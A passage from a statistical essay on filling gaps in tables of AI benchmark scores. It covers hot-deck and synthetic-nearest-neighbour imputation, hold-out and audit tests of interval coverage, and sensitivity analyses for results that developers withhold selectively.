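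When students choose which questions to answer, a fair test must adjust for the difficulty of the questions they chose, which requires knowing how they would have done on the others. Wang and colleagues concluded that choice is compatible with a fair test only when it is unnecessary. According to a later review in *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items* (Patterson, 2013), *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing* (Wainer and Thissen, 1994) explains the dilemma. If all the questions measure one skill, adjusting for difficulty removes any reason to choose, but if students know some topics better than others, scores on different topics measure different things.

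Score matrices have the same problem. A donor is least trustworthy on a benchmark that measures something the others don't, which is also where the missing score would have added the most information.

In other experiments covered by Patterson's review, Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang gave students two essay topics, asked which they preferred, and had them write on both. Between 61% and 92% of students scored higher on their preferred topic, depending on which topic it was. This suggests that students knew something about their unseen scores, but average scores also differed between topics, so some students may have just spotted the easier one.

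Powers and Bennett found that students who chose an essay prompt scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher than students who had to write on it. On a benchmark with a standard deviation of 20 points, an advantage of that size would make donors 2 to 4 points too strong. Gabrielson, Gordon and Engelhard found no advantage when high school students could choose between two topics for persuasive writing.

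So selection by students seems real but modest, and some of it may reflect motivation. This is encouraging for benchmark cells that evaluators left empty because they expected a low score. It's less reassuring about withheld results, because the students had to choose before they saw any score, while a developer can see the score before deciding whether to report it.

Choice can also depend on general ability. In a simulation, Patterson let only students above a certain proficiency recognise and choose the easier of two questions. The statistical model then had serious trouble estimating question properties and marker severity, although it estimated them well when students chose at random. Bradlow and Thomas (1998), in *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice*, derived the conditions under which an analyst can ignore how students chose. *A new item response theory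 model to adjust data allowing examinee choice* restates them. Given the observed answers, the choice must not depend on the unseen answers or on ability. The first condition means that students cannot tell which questions they would get right. For a score matrix, these conditions rule out selection on the specific part and on capability that the observed scores do not capture.

### Synthetic nearest neighbours

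The capability condition is stricter than it needs to be if a method can reconstruct capability from the table. Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Matrix Completion*, developed such a method, called synthetic nearest neighbours. They assume that each score is $\langle u_i,v_j\rangle+\varepsilon_{ij}$. This extends the earlier model from one capability to several. The vector $u_i$ holds a model's hidden capabilities, $v_j$ describes how much benchmark $j$ draws on each of them, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the specific part. To fill a cell, the method takes four steps:

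1. Find a set of anchor models that have a score on the target benchmark, and a set of anchor benchmarks that the recipient has taken. Every anchor model must have a score on every anchor benchmark.
2. Keep only the few strongest patterns in this complete block, and discard the rest as noise.
3. Find weights with which the anchor models together reproduce the recipient's scores on the anchor benchmarks.
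4. Apply the same weights to the anchor models' scores on the target benchmark.

In the earlier five-model example, D scored 80 and 55 on the first two tests. When its third score, 52, was hidden, its three nearest donors gave an average fill of 31.7. With A, B, C and E as anchors, the mixture 1.10A + 0.14B + 0.52C − 0.78E gives almost exactly 80 and 55 on the first two tests. On the third test it gives 44, which is higher than any anchor's score and much closer to 52 than the donor average is. The recipient therefore doesn't need a close match among the anchors. Agarwal and colleagues give the extreme case of a table in which every row is a multiple of the first. A single factor explains the whole table, but an ordinary nearest-neighbour search finds no close neighbours in it.

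The method allows gaps to depend on the hidden capabilities in any way, including through a fixed rule that no model below a certain level takes the test. One gap may also affect the chance of another, and some cells may have had no chance of being run. If the factor model is right and the anchors are varied enough, a weighted mixture can still recover the score that the recipient's capabilities predict.

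The method assumes no selection on the specific part, because it requires $\varepsilon_{ij}$ to average zero given the hidden capabilities and the pattern of gaps. If developers publish only when the specific part is positive, the anchors' scores on the target are 4.8 points too high on average. The weights in D's mixture add up to 0.98, so this error would raise the filled value by about 4.7 points.

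*Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues, 2026), an expanded version by the same team, calls this assumption "fundamentally untestable" and leaves it to be justified by knowledge of the field. Its first simulation compares the method with two standard methods that the researchers adjusted for selective gaps. Synthetic nearest neighbours had the lowest average error when missingness depended on the underlying values, although its errors varied more between trials under the most severe selection. However, the simulated scores contained no noise, so they had no specific part that could affect which scores were missing.

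The 2026 version also provides confidence intervals, but these are for the score that a model's capabilities predict. The score it would actually get also includes the specific part. With a standard deviation of 6 points, that part alone adds about 12 points of uncertainty in either direction, even if nobody withheld any scores.

Sparse tables limit the method further. In *Causal Matrix Completion under Multiple Treatments via Mixed Synthetic Nearest Neighbors*, Luo and Zhang (2026) stress that it needs enough complete anchor data, and they extend it to settings where such data are scarce. Complete blocks in public AI scores are small. The 13-benchmark block that Zeng and Papailiopoulos report has six models, and even under favourable conditions the error bound shrinks only in roughly inverse proportion to the square root of the number of anchor models.

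How much of a score counts as specific depends on which other columns the table has. If a developer hides a poor result on one agent benchmark but publishes three others, a general weakness at agent tasks will show up in those three. Both matching and synthetic neighbours can then partly allow for it. If the developer hides all four, the weakness won't show up anywhere in the model's row.

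## Testing whether the intervals cover

Analysts usually test an imputation method by hiding some known scores, imputing them and comparing the imputed values with the real ones. This hold-out test needs no new runs and can expose poor matches, small donor pools and draws that vary too little. Finding the error caused by withheld results requires running some of the empty cells, because the hidden scores were all published and so can't directly expose that error.

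### Hiding known scores

For a hot deck, the test has five steps:

1. Write down the whole procedure, including the distance measure, the size of the donor pool and the number of filled tables.
2. Choose some filled cells at random and delete their scores.
3. Run the whole procedure on the remaining scores, starting with the standardisation of each column.
4. For each deleted score, record the error of the average fill, whether the interval contains the score, and how wide the interval is.
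5. Repeat with other random choices.

Deleting the scores first prevents leakage, where a hidden score influences its own fill and makes the method look better than it is. Variants of one model also cause leakage. If the table lists a model at medium and high reasoning effort, hiding the score in one row leaves a near-copy in the other.

An experiment by Zeng and Papailiopoulos shows how much a less obvious leak can matter. They gave GPT-5.5 a model's known scores and the results of the five models most correlated with it, then asked for a hidden score. The median error was 3.50 points with the real names in the prompt and 4.70 with neutral labels. The names let GPT-5.5 use what it knew about each model and benchmark, and perhaps remember the hidden score itself. That knowledge would be less useful for a cell that nobody has run.

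Hidden cells also tend to be easier to predict than the cells that need filling, because they belong to models and benchmarks that people test often. Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeated their main test on versions of the table that required different minimum numbers of scores per model and per benchmark. The median error was 4.92 points with no minimum, and 3.83 when every model had at least 15 scores and every benchmark at least 16. An analyst can make the test more realistic by deleting most of a well-tested model's row, leaving only its scores on the few popular benchmarks where an obscure model would have scores.

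### Measuring the intervals

A small median error does not show that the intervals are honest. Two methods could give identical average fills, one with an interval of 3 points either way and the other with an interval of 15, and a test of point error could not tell them apart. Coverage alone is not enough either, since an interval from 0 to 100 contains every percentage score. The interval score combines coverage and width. For a 95% interval from $l$ to $u$ and a real score $y$, it is

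$$S=(u-l)+\frac{2}{0.05}\Big[\max(0,\,l-y)+\max(0,\,y-u)\Big]$$

Lower scores are better. The first term is the interval's width, and the second adds 40 points for every point by which the interval misses. An analyst gets the lowest average score by reporting the true 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Model Z's missing third score had two candidate intervals, 25.2 to 38.1 from plain draws and 11.6 to 51.7 after the correction for having only three donors. If Z's real score is 30, the narrow interval has an interval score of 12.9, but if it is 45, that rises to 289. The wide interval scores 40.1 in both cases. We can tell which method is better by averaging these interval scores over many hidden cells, but not from a single cell.

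The hidden score comes from one run, so the interval has to allow for random variation in that run. An interval for a model's long-run accuracy can be correct and still miss the hidden score too often.

Analysts should also test whether the intervals cover the quantity they plan to publish. In the earlier example of a rough private forecast, intervals covered 86% of individual missing scores but contained the benchmark's mean only about 2% of the time.

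To test the interval for a benchmark's mean, the analyst can take a column with 40 real scores, treat those 40 models as the whole population and hide 30 of the scores. The procedure then fills the 30 gaps and gives an interval, which the analyst can check against the known mean. The interval should leave out sampling variance, because including it would make the procedure look safer than it is.

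Testing the interval for a model's composite score requires hiding several cells in that model's row together, so that errors from a shared donor can add up. To test rankings, the analyst can collect all the pairs of models in which one beats the other in about 80% of the filled tables. The model that wins more often should have the higher real score in about 80% of those pairs.

Repeating the test reuses the same scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos made about 20,000 predictions with each method, but their table has only 2,604 scores, so each score was hidden about eight times on average. To measure the uncertainty in the estimated coverage, the analyst should resample developers or models, not individual predictions.

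### Microsoft's hold-out tests

In their main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid a random half of each model's scores and predicted them from the other half and the rest of the table. They tried each of their twelve methods with seven ways of transforming the scores. Half of the errors are smaller in size than the median absolute error.

| Method | Median absolute error, in points | Hidden cells predicted |
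|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's average | 10.0 | 100% |
| Model-KNN, ten neighbours | 5.4 | 100% |
| Regression on similar benchmarks | 4.6 | 84% |
| Rank-2 matrix completion | 4.6 | 100% |

Each of the four rows uses the best or nearly the best transformation for its method. The chosen method, rank-2 matrix completion, adjusts for each model's and benchmark's average, then describes what remains with two factors. Its exact error was 4.63 points. Regression did equally well but left 16% of the cells blank, and those may have been the harder ones. A hot deck with a maximum distance also leaves blanks, so a fair comparison with another method has to use only the cells that both fill. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use "coverage" to mean the share of cells predicted, which is unrelated to how often intervals contain the true score.

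Predicting each score from the benchmark's average left 10.0 points of error. Model-KNN, the method most similar to a hot deck, removed 4.6 of those points, and matrix completion removed 5.4. This is good evidence that the published scores of similar models help predict one another.

A single hot-deck draw would be less accurate than Model-KNN's average of ten neighbours. If the recipient and its donors scatter independently around the same value, the error of one draw has a variance of $2\sigma^2$, compared with $1.1\sigma^2$ for the average, so the median error would rise from 5.4 points to about 7.3. Single draws are less accurate because they vary as much as real scores do. Averaging over many filled tables recovers the lost accuracy.

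Ten was also the most neighbours that Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried, and it performed best under every transformation. An analyst who chose a donor pool's size by point error would probably pick a large one too, because averaging more scores cancels more noise. The interval score is a better guide because it also penalises a pool whose scores spread too widely or too little.

### Predicting a new model

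When cells are hidden at random, the table already contains the successors and close rivals of the models being predicted. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's test on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1 is harder because it used only data from before each model's release, plus one, five or ten of the model's own scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

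These figures overstate the value of the extra scores because they count the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. Six of the models had fewer than 25 public scores, so revealing ten automatically removed at least 40% of the error. Their typical error with ten known scores was 1.35 points, compared with 4.2 for the nine models with more than 40 public scores.

A rough correction assumes that prediction errors are normally distributed for the typical model in the test, which had 34 public scores. The median error on the cells that remained hidden is then about 9.5 points with one known score, 6.0 with five and 4.6 with ten. A single public score therefore barely improves predictions for a new model over having none, but five or ten scores still help a lot.

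Zeng and Papailiopoulos also searched for the five benchmarks that best predict a model's other scores. The median error was 3.93 points when GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 were known, and 4.55 points with a cheaper set of five. Both medians again count the known scores as zero error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the benchmarks using the same scores they then predicted, and they warn against reading the results as a forecast for other tables.

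The 83.8% of model pairs ordered correctly came from leaderboards that combined real scores with predictions. Some of these pairs included one real score, which makes them easier to order than pairs in which both scores are missing. The test also did not require the method to report its confidence in each order, so it gives no evidence about the coverage of a ranking.

### What makes a prediction worse

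The median does not show how much the error varied between models, which was about fortyfold across the 84. To find out why it varied, Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran ablations, in which they removed one kind of evidence and measured how the error changed.

| Evidence removed | Did predictions get worse? | $p$-value, percentage error | $p$-value, error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models correlating at 0.95 or more with the target | Yes | below 0.001 | 0.004 |
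| All other models from the same developer | Not clearly | 0.011 | 0.094 |
| Half of the target model's remaining scores | Yes | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Benchmarks correlating at 0.85 or more with the target | Yes | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| All benchmarks in the same category | No sign of it | 0.832 | 0.725 |

A $p$-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if removing the evidence had no effect. It does not measure how much worse the predictions became. The results for developers and categories also depend on what was left in the table. A GPT model without its siblings may still have a close rival from another company, so the result does not show that siblings are poor donors.

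In the experiment on recent models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos sorted all 84 models by release date, revealed three scores for each model in the newest third, and predicted their other scores from either the oldest third or the middle third. The middle third gave lower errors, with a $p$-value of 0.002 on both measures. They also found that high-scoring models were easier to predict and that benchmarks with widely spread scores were harder. The clear results held after correction for the 32 tests they ran.

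For a hot deck, these findings suggest repeating the coverage test with each recipient's closest peer removed. Many of the models with the emptiest rows have no close peer, so average coverage may be poor evidence about them. The analyst should also report coverage separately for strong and weak models, for new and old models, and for columns with many and few observed scores.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos turned such warning signs into a risk score for each cell, based on the amount of evidence near the cell and the disagreement between several prediction methods. The median error was 3.10 points for the most trusted 60% of cells, 2.51 for the most trusted 40% and 1.83 for the most trusted 20%. A similar score for a hot deck could use the distance to the donors and the spread of their results.

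### Intervals from past errors

Zeng and Papailiopoulos then built conformal intervals, whose width comes from a method's past errors on hidden scores. They divided each error by its cell's risk score, found the value that 90% of these ratios fell below, and multiplied that value by the new cell's risk score. The result is the distance from the prediction to each end of a 90% interval.

These intervals were about 19.6 points wide at the 80% level, 27.0 at 90% and 35.4 at 95%. A 90% interval extends about 13.5 points either way, too wide to separate most models at the top of a leaderboard. Normally distributed errors with the same median size would give widths of only 17.6, 22.6 and 26.9 points. Large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies, so an analyst who calculates an interval from the median error alone will make it too narrow.

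A separate experiment measured coverage at the 80% level. It used the 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores, hid the same ten scores on each, and revealed between five and 20 of the others.

| Scores revealed in the column | Median error | Coverage of 80% intervals | Median width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.83 | 79.9% | 32.3 |
| 10 | 4.96 | 79.8% | 25.3 |
| 15 | 4.93 | 80.0% | 23.3 |
| 20 | 4.69 | 79.8% | 23.0 |

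Coverage is almost exactly right even with five scores, because the intervals widen to allow for the weaker evidence. Most of the narrowing comes from the first few extra scores. A multiply imputed hot deck should also have to maintain its coverage when evidence is weak. With three donors, plain draws would fail this test, because their nominal 95% intervals cover only 70% of the time even when the donors match perfectly.

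However, this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method sets each interval's width so that the intended share of past errors would fit inside. The intervals will therefore usually contain that share of scores in new cells of the same kind. The share is also an average, so the intervals could contain 90% of the scores of well-known models and 70% of the scores of obscure ones and still average 80%.

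### Hidden scores are not withheld scores

A method can pass all of these tests and still fail on the cells that are actually missing. In the earlier example, donors match perfectly on capability, but developers publish only scores whose specific part is positive. If the analyst hides some published scores as a test, the interval from the donors will contain 95% of them, but only 30% of the scores that developers withheld. The average error on the hidden scores will be close to zero, although the fills for the withheld scores are 9.6 points too high. Hiding more published scores would make the analyst more confident in the method without correcting this error.

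The same is true of the median error of 4.63 points and the conformal intervals. Both describe published scores, so they apply far better to cells left empty because of cost or a deadline than to cells left empty because the result was bad.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos recorded the source of every score in their table, which allows a partial check. An analyst could hide only the scores from independent evaluators who publish everything, then fill those cells using only donors whose scores came from developers. If the real scores were lower on average than the filled ones, either selective reporting by developers or favourable test settings would explain the gap. The check works only for benchmarks with both kinds of score, and independent evaluators mostly test well-known models.

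### Masks that imitate real gaps

A mask is the pattern of cells the analyst hides. A random mask gives every published score the same chance of being hidden and mainly tests the matching and the size of the draws. A temporal mask removes later models and most of a new model's row, which tests whether older donors can supply the missing scores. All 27 models in the temporal test described above had more than 20 public scores, so that test shows little about models with nearly empty rows.

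To mimic selective reporting, the analyst hides mainly disappointing scores. The analyst predicts each published score from the model's other results, and the further a score falls below its prediction, the more likely it is to be hidden. The analyst then fills the hidden cells from the remaining scores to see how quickly coverage would fall if developers withheld scores this way.

This kind of mask usually understates the damage, because the worst scores are already missing from the table. In the example where developers publish only positive specific parts, suppose the analyst hides the lower half of the published scores. The remaining donors are then 5.7 points stronger on average than the hidden cells, whereas the difference in the real gaps is 9.6 points. The analyst also has to guess the rule that determines which scores are missing, so the result is a stress test, not an estimate of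 coverage.

Researchers can avoid the first problem by starting from complete data. *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (Feitelberg, Saha et al., 2025) introduced MissBench, a test collection that applies 11 patterns of gaps to 42 small datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and engineering. One pattern is MCAR, one is MAR and nine are MNAR. In one of the MNAR patterns, values outside a certain range are missing, as they would be if a sensor could not read them. This resembles a developer withholding every score below a threshold.

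Feitelberg and colleagues used the collection to compare their own neural network with 14 established methods. A version trained only on MCAR gaps performed well across all 11 patterns, and versions trained for one pattern beat the established methods on that pattern. When they trained one network on MCAR, MAR and MNAR gaps together, it specialized in the MNAR pattern and performed worse overall. An analyst who tunes a donor rule to one assumed form of withholding could likewise make the rule worse overall.

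The comparison measures typical error size, so a method can rank first even if its intervals miss most of the withheld values. Choosing a version trained for the right missingness pattern also requires knowing that pattern, which we generally can't determine from the observed data. Feitelberg and colleagues add that even tests for MCAR have little power in small datasets.

Simulations of AI evaluations give similar results. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* describes a method that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from right and wrong answers. The researchers simulated answers, usually for 1,000 models and 1,000 questions, deleted some of them in several patterns and at several rates, and repeated each design 50 times. Across the patterns and rates, their method's estimates were about as accurate as those of competing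 methods, or more accurate.

This is encouraging for estimates of general ability, which draw on many answers, but it is weaker evidence about a single empty cell. The artificial answers followed the same formula that the method fits, the tables were much larger than a public score matrix, and the accuracy measures did not include interval coverage.

### How many empty cells to run

An audit sample is a set of unrun cells that the analyst chooses at random and then runs. The analyst should finalize the fills and intervals before seeing any results, and publish every result. The main quantity is the average difference between the fills and the real scores, which estimates the shift $\delta$.

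If the differences have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of cells needed to detect a shift of $\delta$ with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With $\sigma=6$ and $\delta=5$, this gives 11.3, so about 12 cells are enough. At 80% power, the audit would detect a real 5-point shift four times in five. The formula assumes that $\sigma$ is known, and estimating it from the same sample raises the requirement to about 14. If each fill averages only three donors, random variation among the donors raises the standard deviation to 6.9 points, and the formula gives 16. Detecting a 2-point shift with $\sigma=6$ requires 71 cells.

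Twelve cells can be enough to detect a shift but are too few to estimate it precisely. If the real scores fell 5 points below the fills on average, the 95% interval for the shift would run from about 1.2 to 8.8 points. With 40 cells, it would run from about 3.1 to 6.9.

Estimating coverage takes more cells, because each cell shows only whether the interval covered its score. If the true coverage is 90%, an audit of 40 cells estimates it with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/40}$, or about 5 percentage points. Reducing that to 2 points takes 225 cells. An audit of 40 cells can't reliably distinguish 90% coverage from 95%, but it would easily detect coverage of 30%.

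These numbers assume that the cells are independent. Suppose the audit uses 12 cells, four from each of three models, and errors within a row have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average is then 2.5 times as large, so the audit gives about as much information as five independent cells. Spreading the sample over many models, developers and benchmarks avoids most of this loss.

A purely random sample may also contain few of the suspicious cells. If developers withheld a tenth of the missing scores and the fills for those scores are 9.6 points too high, the average shift over all gaps is only about 1 point, and a sample of 12 would include about one withheld score. An analyst could use the reason codes to pick 20 cells coded "withheld" and 20 from the rest, run them, and estimate a shift for each group. To average over the whole table, the analyst would need to weight each shift by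 its group's share of the gaps.

### Withdrawn models, changed settings and cost

Some of the chosen cells will belong to models that nobody can run any more. Replacing those cells with convenient ones would reintroduce selection into the audit, so it is better to keep them in the count and report coverage as a range. Suppose that five of 40 models can no longer be run and that the intervals contain 33 of the other 35 scores. Coverage is 94% among the cells that could be run, but across all 40 it could be between 83% and 95%. An audit limited to models with downloadable weights would rarely have this problem, but it might not represent closed models.

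The audit will also use its own prompts, software and reasoning settings, while the donors' scores come from many different ones. A change of software alone can move a score by more than 5 points, which is as large as the shift the audit is looking for. To check for this, the analyst can re-run some of the donors on the same benchmarks. If the new scores for the unrun cells are 6 points below their fills, and the donors' new scores are 4 points below their published ones, only 2 of those 6 points reflect weaker recipients.

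The other 4 points may come from the new settings, from luck in the donors' original runs, or from both. They belong in the shift if the estimand is the result under the audit's settings, but if it is the result a developer would have published, any part due to the settings does not belong there.

Evaluators can reduce the cost and still select cells at random. On EarthVerse, testing a model cost between $43 and $3,272, so 40 runs could cost from about $1,700 to $131,000. A standard solution in survey sampling is to make a cell's chance of selection inversely proportional to the square root of its cost. The most expensive model would then be about a ninth as likely to be selected as the cheapest, so its result would count about nine times as much in the average.

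Running part of a test on more models can further reduce the number of answers needed. On a 200-question benchmark with scores near 50%, a full run contributes about 3.5 points of noise to the 6-point standard deviation. A random sample of 50 questions contributes about 7.1 points, which raises the standard deviation to 8.6 points and the number of cells needed to 24. But 24 runs of 50 questions take 1,200 answers, half as many as 12 full runs. The shorter runs are suitable for estimating an average shift. To check intervals that describe a full test, the analyst has to run all 200 questions or widen the intervals to allow for the extra noise.

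## Showing how conclusions change with the assumption

An analyst who can't run the empty cells can still work out how wrong the filled-in scores would have to be to change a conclusion. The methods for doing this differ in how much they assume about the missing scores. Stronger assumptions give more powerful conclusions that are harder to believe, a trade-off the economist Charles Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*. A sensible analysis therefore starts with the weakest assumption.

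### Worst-case bounds

Model Z scored 70 and 40 on its first two tests and was not run on the third. Scores range from 0 to 100, so Z's three-test average is between $(70+40+0)/3$, or 36.7, and $(70+40+100)/3$, or 70. Calculating these bounds requires no donors and no assumption about why the cell is empty.

Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, gives the general formula. If a share $\pi$ of the cells have scores, and those scores average $\bar y$, the mean of all the cells lies between

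$$\pi\bar y \quad\text{and}\quad \pi\bar y+100(1-\pi)$$

The distance between the two limits is 100 points times the share of empty cells. For a column with 20 scores from 84 models, that is 76 points. Only real scores or further assumptions can reduce it.

According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing data in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often so wide. Manski later revived the idea. He applied it, for example, to the US family poverty rate for 2001, when 43.6% of the interviewed families had missing income data. The Census Bureau's hot deck put the rate at 14.6%, but with no assumption about the missing incomes, it could have been from 11.0% to 31.5%. The range is narrower than 43.6 points, probably because many families had reported part of their income. Manski objects that the Bureau's documentation contains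 no evidence that the copied incomes resemble the real ones.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows the bounds. For Z, each row below adds an assumption to those above it.

| Assumption about Z's third score | Possible scores | Three-test average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100 | 36.7 to 70.0 |
| It is no higher than the column's best score | 0 to 52 | 36.7 to 54.0 |
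| It is no higher than the average of its three donors | 0 to 31.7 | 36.7 to 47.2 |
| It is at most 15 points below that average | 16.7 to 31.7 | 42.2 to 47.2 |
| It equals that average | 31.7 | 47.2 |

Suppose a rival scored 62, 44 and 26 on the three tests, for an average of 44.0. Only the last assumption puts Z ahead for certain, though the one before it comes close. The ranking therefore depends on how far below its donors Z could plausibly score.

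### Subtracting a shift

In the shift method, the analyst draws fills from the donors as usual, subtracts an assumed shift $\delta$ from each one, and combines the tables again. Murray notes that multiple imputation can handle scores that are missing not at random (MNAR), as long as the imputer makes an explicit assumption of this kind.

The five scores imputed for Z averaged 32.4, which made its average across the three tests 47.5. Each point subtracted from the imputed scores lowers that average by a third of a point.

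| Shift $\delta$ | Average fill | Z's three-test average | Lead over the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.4 | 47.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 27.4 | 45.8 | 1.8 |
| 10.4 | 22.0 | 44.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 | 17.4 | 42.5 | −1.5 |

The reversal value is therefore 10.4 points. The estimated order changes there, but the lead may be uncertain at much smaller shifts. If each of the rival's tests also had 200 tasks, the lead of 3.5 points would have a standard error of about 3 even with no shift.

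A fixed shift moves the interval without widening it. All five fills fall by the same amount, so the between-imputation variance does not change. At $\delta=10.4$, Z's standard error is 2.26 instead of 2.31. Each interval is conditional on its value of $\delta$ being exactly right.

Subtracting 15 points from a fill of 12 gives −3, which is an impossible score. Shifting the logit instead avoids this. A logit shift that lowers 32.4 to 22.0 would lower 95 to about 92 and 5 to about 3.

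### Could selective reporting produce a shift of 10.4 points?

In the earlier example where developers published only scores with a positive specific part, the fills were 9.6 points too high on average. That rule withholds exactly the lower half of the scores, so no other rule could produce a larger average gap with half the scores missing and a standard deviation of 6 points among equally capable models. If 64 of 84 scores were missing, the limit would be about 10.2 points. Selective reporting would therefore be unlikely to produce an average shift of 10.4 points in a column like this, unless the donors were also more capable than the recipients.

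That makes Z's lead fairly robust to selective reporting on average, but it doesn't settle which of these two models ranks higher. Z's score may be further below its donors' scores than the average withheld score is. The limit also rises to 10.9 points if developers hide only the worst 16% of results. If Z's cell has the reason code "withheld", 10.4 points is only a modest safety margin. If the code is "cost", the donors may well be too weak, and Z's true lead may be larger than 3.5 points.

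In his textbook section *Nonignorable missing data*, Van Buuren uses similar reasoning to judge which shifts in blood pressure are plausible. He supposes that the chance of a reading being recorded rises from 65% at 100 mmHg to 100% at 200 mmHg. The missing readings then average 138.6 and the recorded ones 151.6, a difference of 13. He calls this pattern fairly extreme, so he treats shifts of 5 or 10 as most likely and 20 as too extreme to consider. Only 12% of the readings are missing, so the 13-point difference moves the overall average by just 1.6. A column of AI scores with 64 of 84 cells empty is far more sensitive, because a 13-point shift in the missing scores would move its mean by almost 10 points.

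The shift $\delta$ should cover only the difference that matching has missed. If models without a score are 12 points weaker than models with one, and matching on other benchmarks already lowers the imputed scores by 8, then $\delta$ is 4. Subtracting all 12 would count 8 of those points twice.

When both models in a comparison have empty cells, the analyst needs a shift for each model. If both are missing the same number of scores, equal shifts cancel out, so the order changes only if one developer was more selective than the other. According to *Nonignorable missing data*, medical regulators favour a version of this method in which the shift varies separately for each treatment group. The analyst can then do what statisticians call a tipping-point analysis by plotting the results on a grid and marking where the conclusion changes.

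### Letting the shift vary

To report one interval instead of a table of shifts, the analyst can draw a new $\delta$ for each filled table. If $\delta$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 8 points, it adds $(8/3)^2$, or 7.1, to the between-imputation variance of Z's average. With five tables, the standard error rises from 2.3 to about 3.7. With many tables, it settles near 3.5, and the 95% interval runs from about 40 to 54.

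Siddique, Harel and Crespi (2012), in *Addressing missing data mechanism uncertainty using multiple-model multiple imputation*, developed a version that draws $M$ assumptions and makes $N$ fills under each. Fills that share an assumption are not independent, so Rubin's ordinary rules no longer apply. The total variance is instead

$$T=U+\Big(1+\frac1M\Big)B_\delta+\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)W$$

where $B_\delta$ is the variance between the averages for different assumptions, and $W$ is the variance among fills that share one. With a single fill per assumption, the last term disappears and the formula is the same as Rubin's.

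Filling the cell several times under each assumption shows how much of the uncertainty comes from $\delta$. For Z, the missing score accounts for 25% of the total variance when $\delta$ is fixed and 69% when it varies. By Siddique and colleagues' measure, $\delta$ then accounts for about 64% of the missing information. They expect most researchers to want this share to be no more than half unless they have very little confidence in their imputation model, so choosing a standard deviation of 8 implies serious doubt about Z's donors.

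Siddique and colleagues simulated a trial with 300 participants in which two-thirds dropped out and the dropouts improved less. Imputing as though the data were missing at random (MAR) biased the treatment slope by 33%, and the 95% intervals almost never contained the true value. To reflect doubt about that assumption, they then multiplied the imputed values by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Coverage rose to 99.5%, but the bias remained and the intervals became more than four times as wide. When they instead used a fixed factor of 1.7, which was nearly right, the bias almost vanished and the intervals were less than half as wide as those from the random factor.

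The interval is therefore only as reliable as the distribution chosen for $\delta$, and an audit is the best basis for choosing it. If 12 randomly chosen cells fell 5 points below their fills on average, with a standard deviation of 6, the analyst could give $\delta$ a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 1.7. Z's average would then be 45.8, with a standard error of 2.4. This assumes that the audited cells were empty for the same kinds of reasons as Z's.

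Reason codes give rougher guidance. Suppose Z's code is "unknown" and the analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer withheld the score, in which case $\delta$ is 9.6, and a 70% chance that the reason had nothing to do with the score, in which case $\delta$ is 0. Then $\delta$ has a mean of 2.9 and a standard deviation of 4.4. The 30% is a judgement, but readers can see it and replace it with their own.

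In each filled table, the analyst should draw one $\delta$ for all cells with the same code, because $\delta$ represents an average error that those cells share. In the column with 64 gaps, a shared $\delta$ with a standard deviation of 8 adds 6.1 points of uncertainty to the benchmark's mean. Separate draws for each cell would add only 0.8 points, because the errors would mostly cancel.

### Favouring low-scoring donors

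The nonignorable approximate Bayesian bootstrap changes which donors the analyst draws, so every fill remains a real score. The analyst resamples donors with probability proportional to $y^c$, where $y$ is the donor's score. A negative $c$ favours low scores, a positive $c$ favours high ones, and $c=0$ gives the ordinary version, in which all donors are equally likely to be drawn.

Z's donors scored 31, 36 and 28. Their average fill falls from 31.7 at $c=0$ to 31.3 at $c=-1$ and 30.7 at $c=-3$. No value of $c$ can lower it below 28, the lowest donor score, so we can't use these donors to test a drop of more than 3.7 points.

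Siddique and Harel (2009) therefore recommend looser matching with this bootstrap, which their program *MIDAS* combines with a hot deck. MIDAS weights donors by closeness, so looser matching gives distant donors a better chance of selection. However, the bootstrap can then favour models that are weak at everything. If all five models in Z's column are eligible and $c=-3$, Model E, which scored 12, has an 84% chance of selection at each draw of the resample, compared with 20% normally. Lowering the fills this way mostly replaces Z with a far less capable model, whereas selective reporting concerns models as capable as Z that did badly on one test.

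Siddique and Belin (2008) found in *Using an Approximate Bayesian Bootstrap to multiply impute nonignorable missing data* that using a different type of bootstrap for each filled table gave intervals with their stated coverage. Siddique and Harel illustrate this with reading scores from 69 families, using powers of −3, −2, −1, 0 and 1 for five tables. The estimated effect of high parental risk on the logarithm of the child's score was −0.106, compared with −0.117 from an ordinary hot deck and −0.182 from the complete cases alone. Imputing changed the estimate much more than favouring low scores did.

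For a score matrix, the shift method is usually the better choice. It can impute scores below the lowest donor's score, and its assumption is expressed in points, which readers can understand more easily than a power.

### Proxy pattern-mixture analysis

If the estimand is a benchmark's mean, the analyst can use the other columns to estimate how large the selection might be. Andridge and Little (2011), in *Proxy Pattern-Mixture Analysis for Survey Nonresponse*, first predict the target score for every case from the variables they have for everyone. This prediction is the proxy, $x$. They then compare its average among cases with a score, $\bar x_R$, with its average among all cases, $\bar x$. The adjusted mean is

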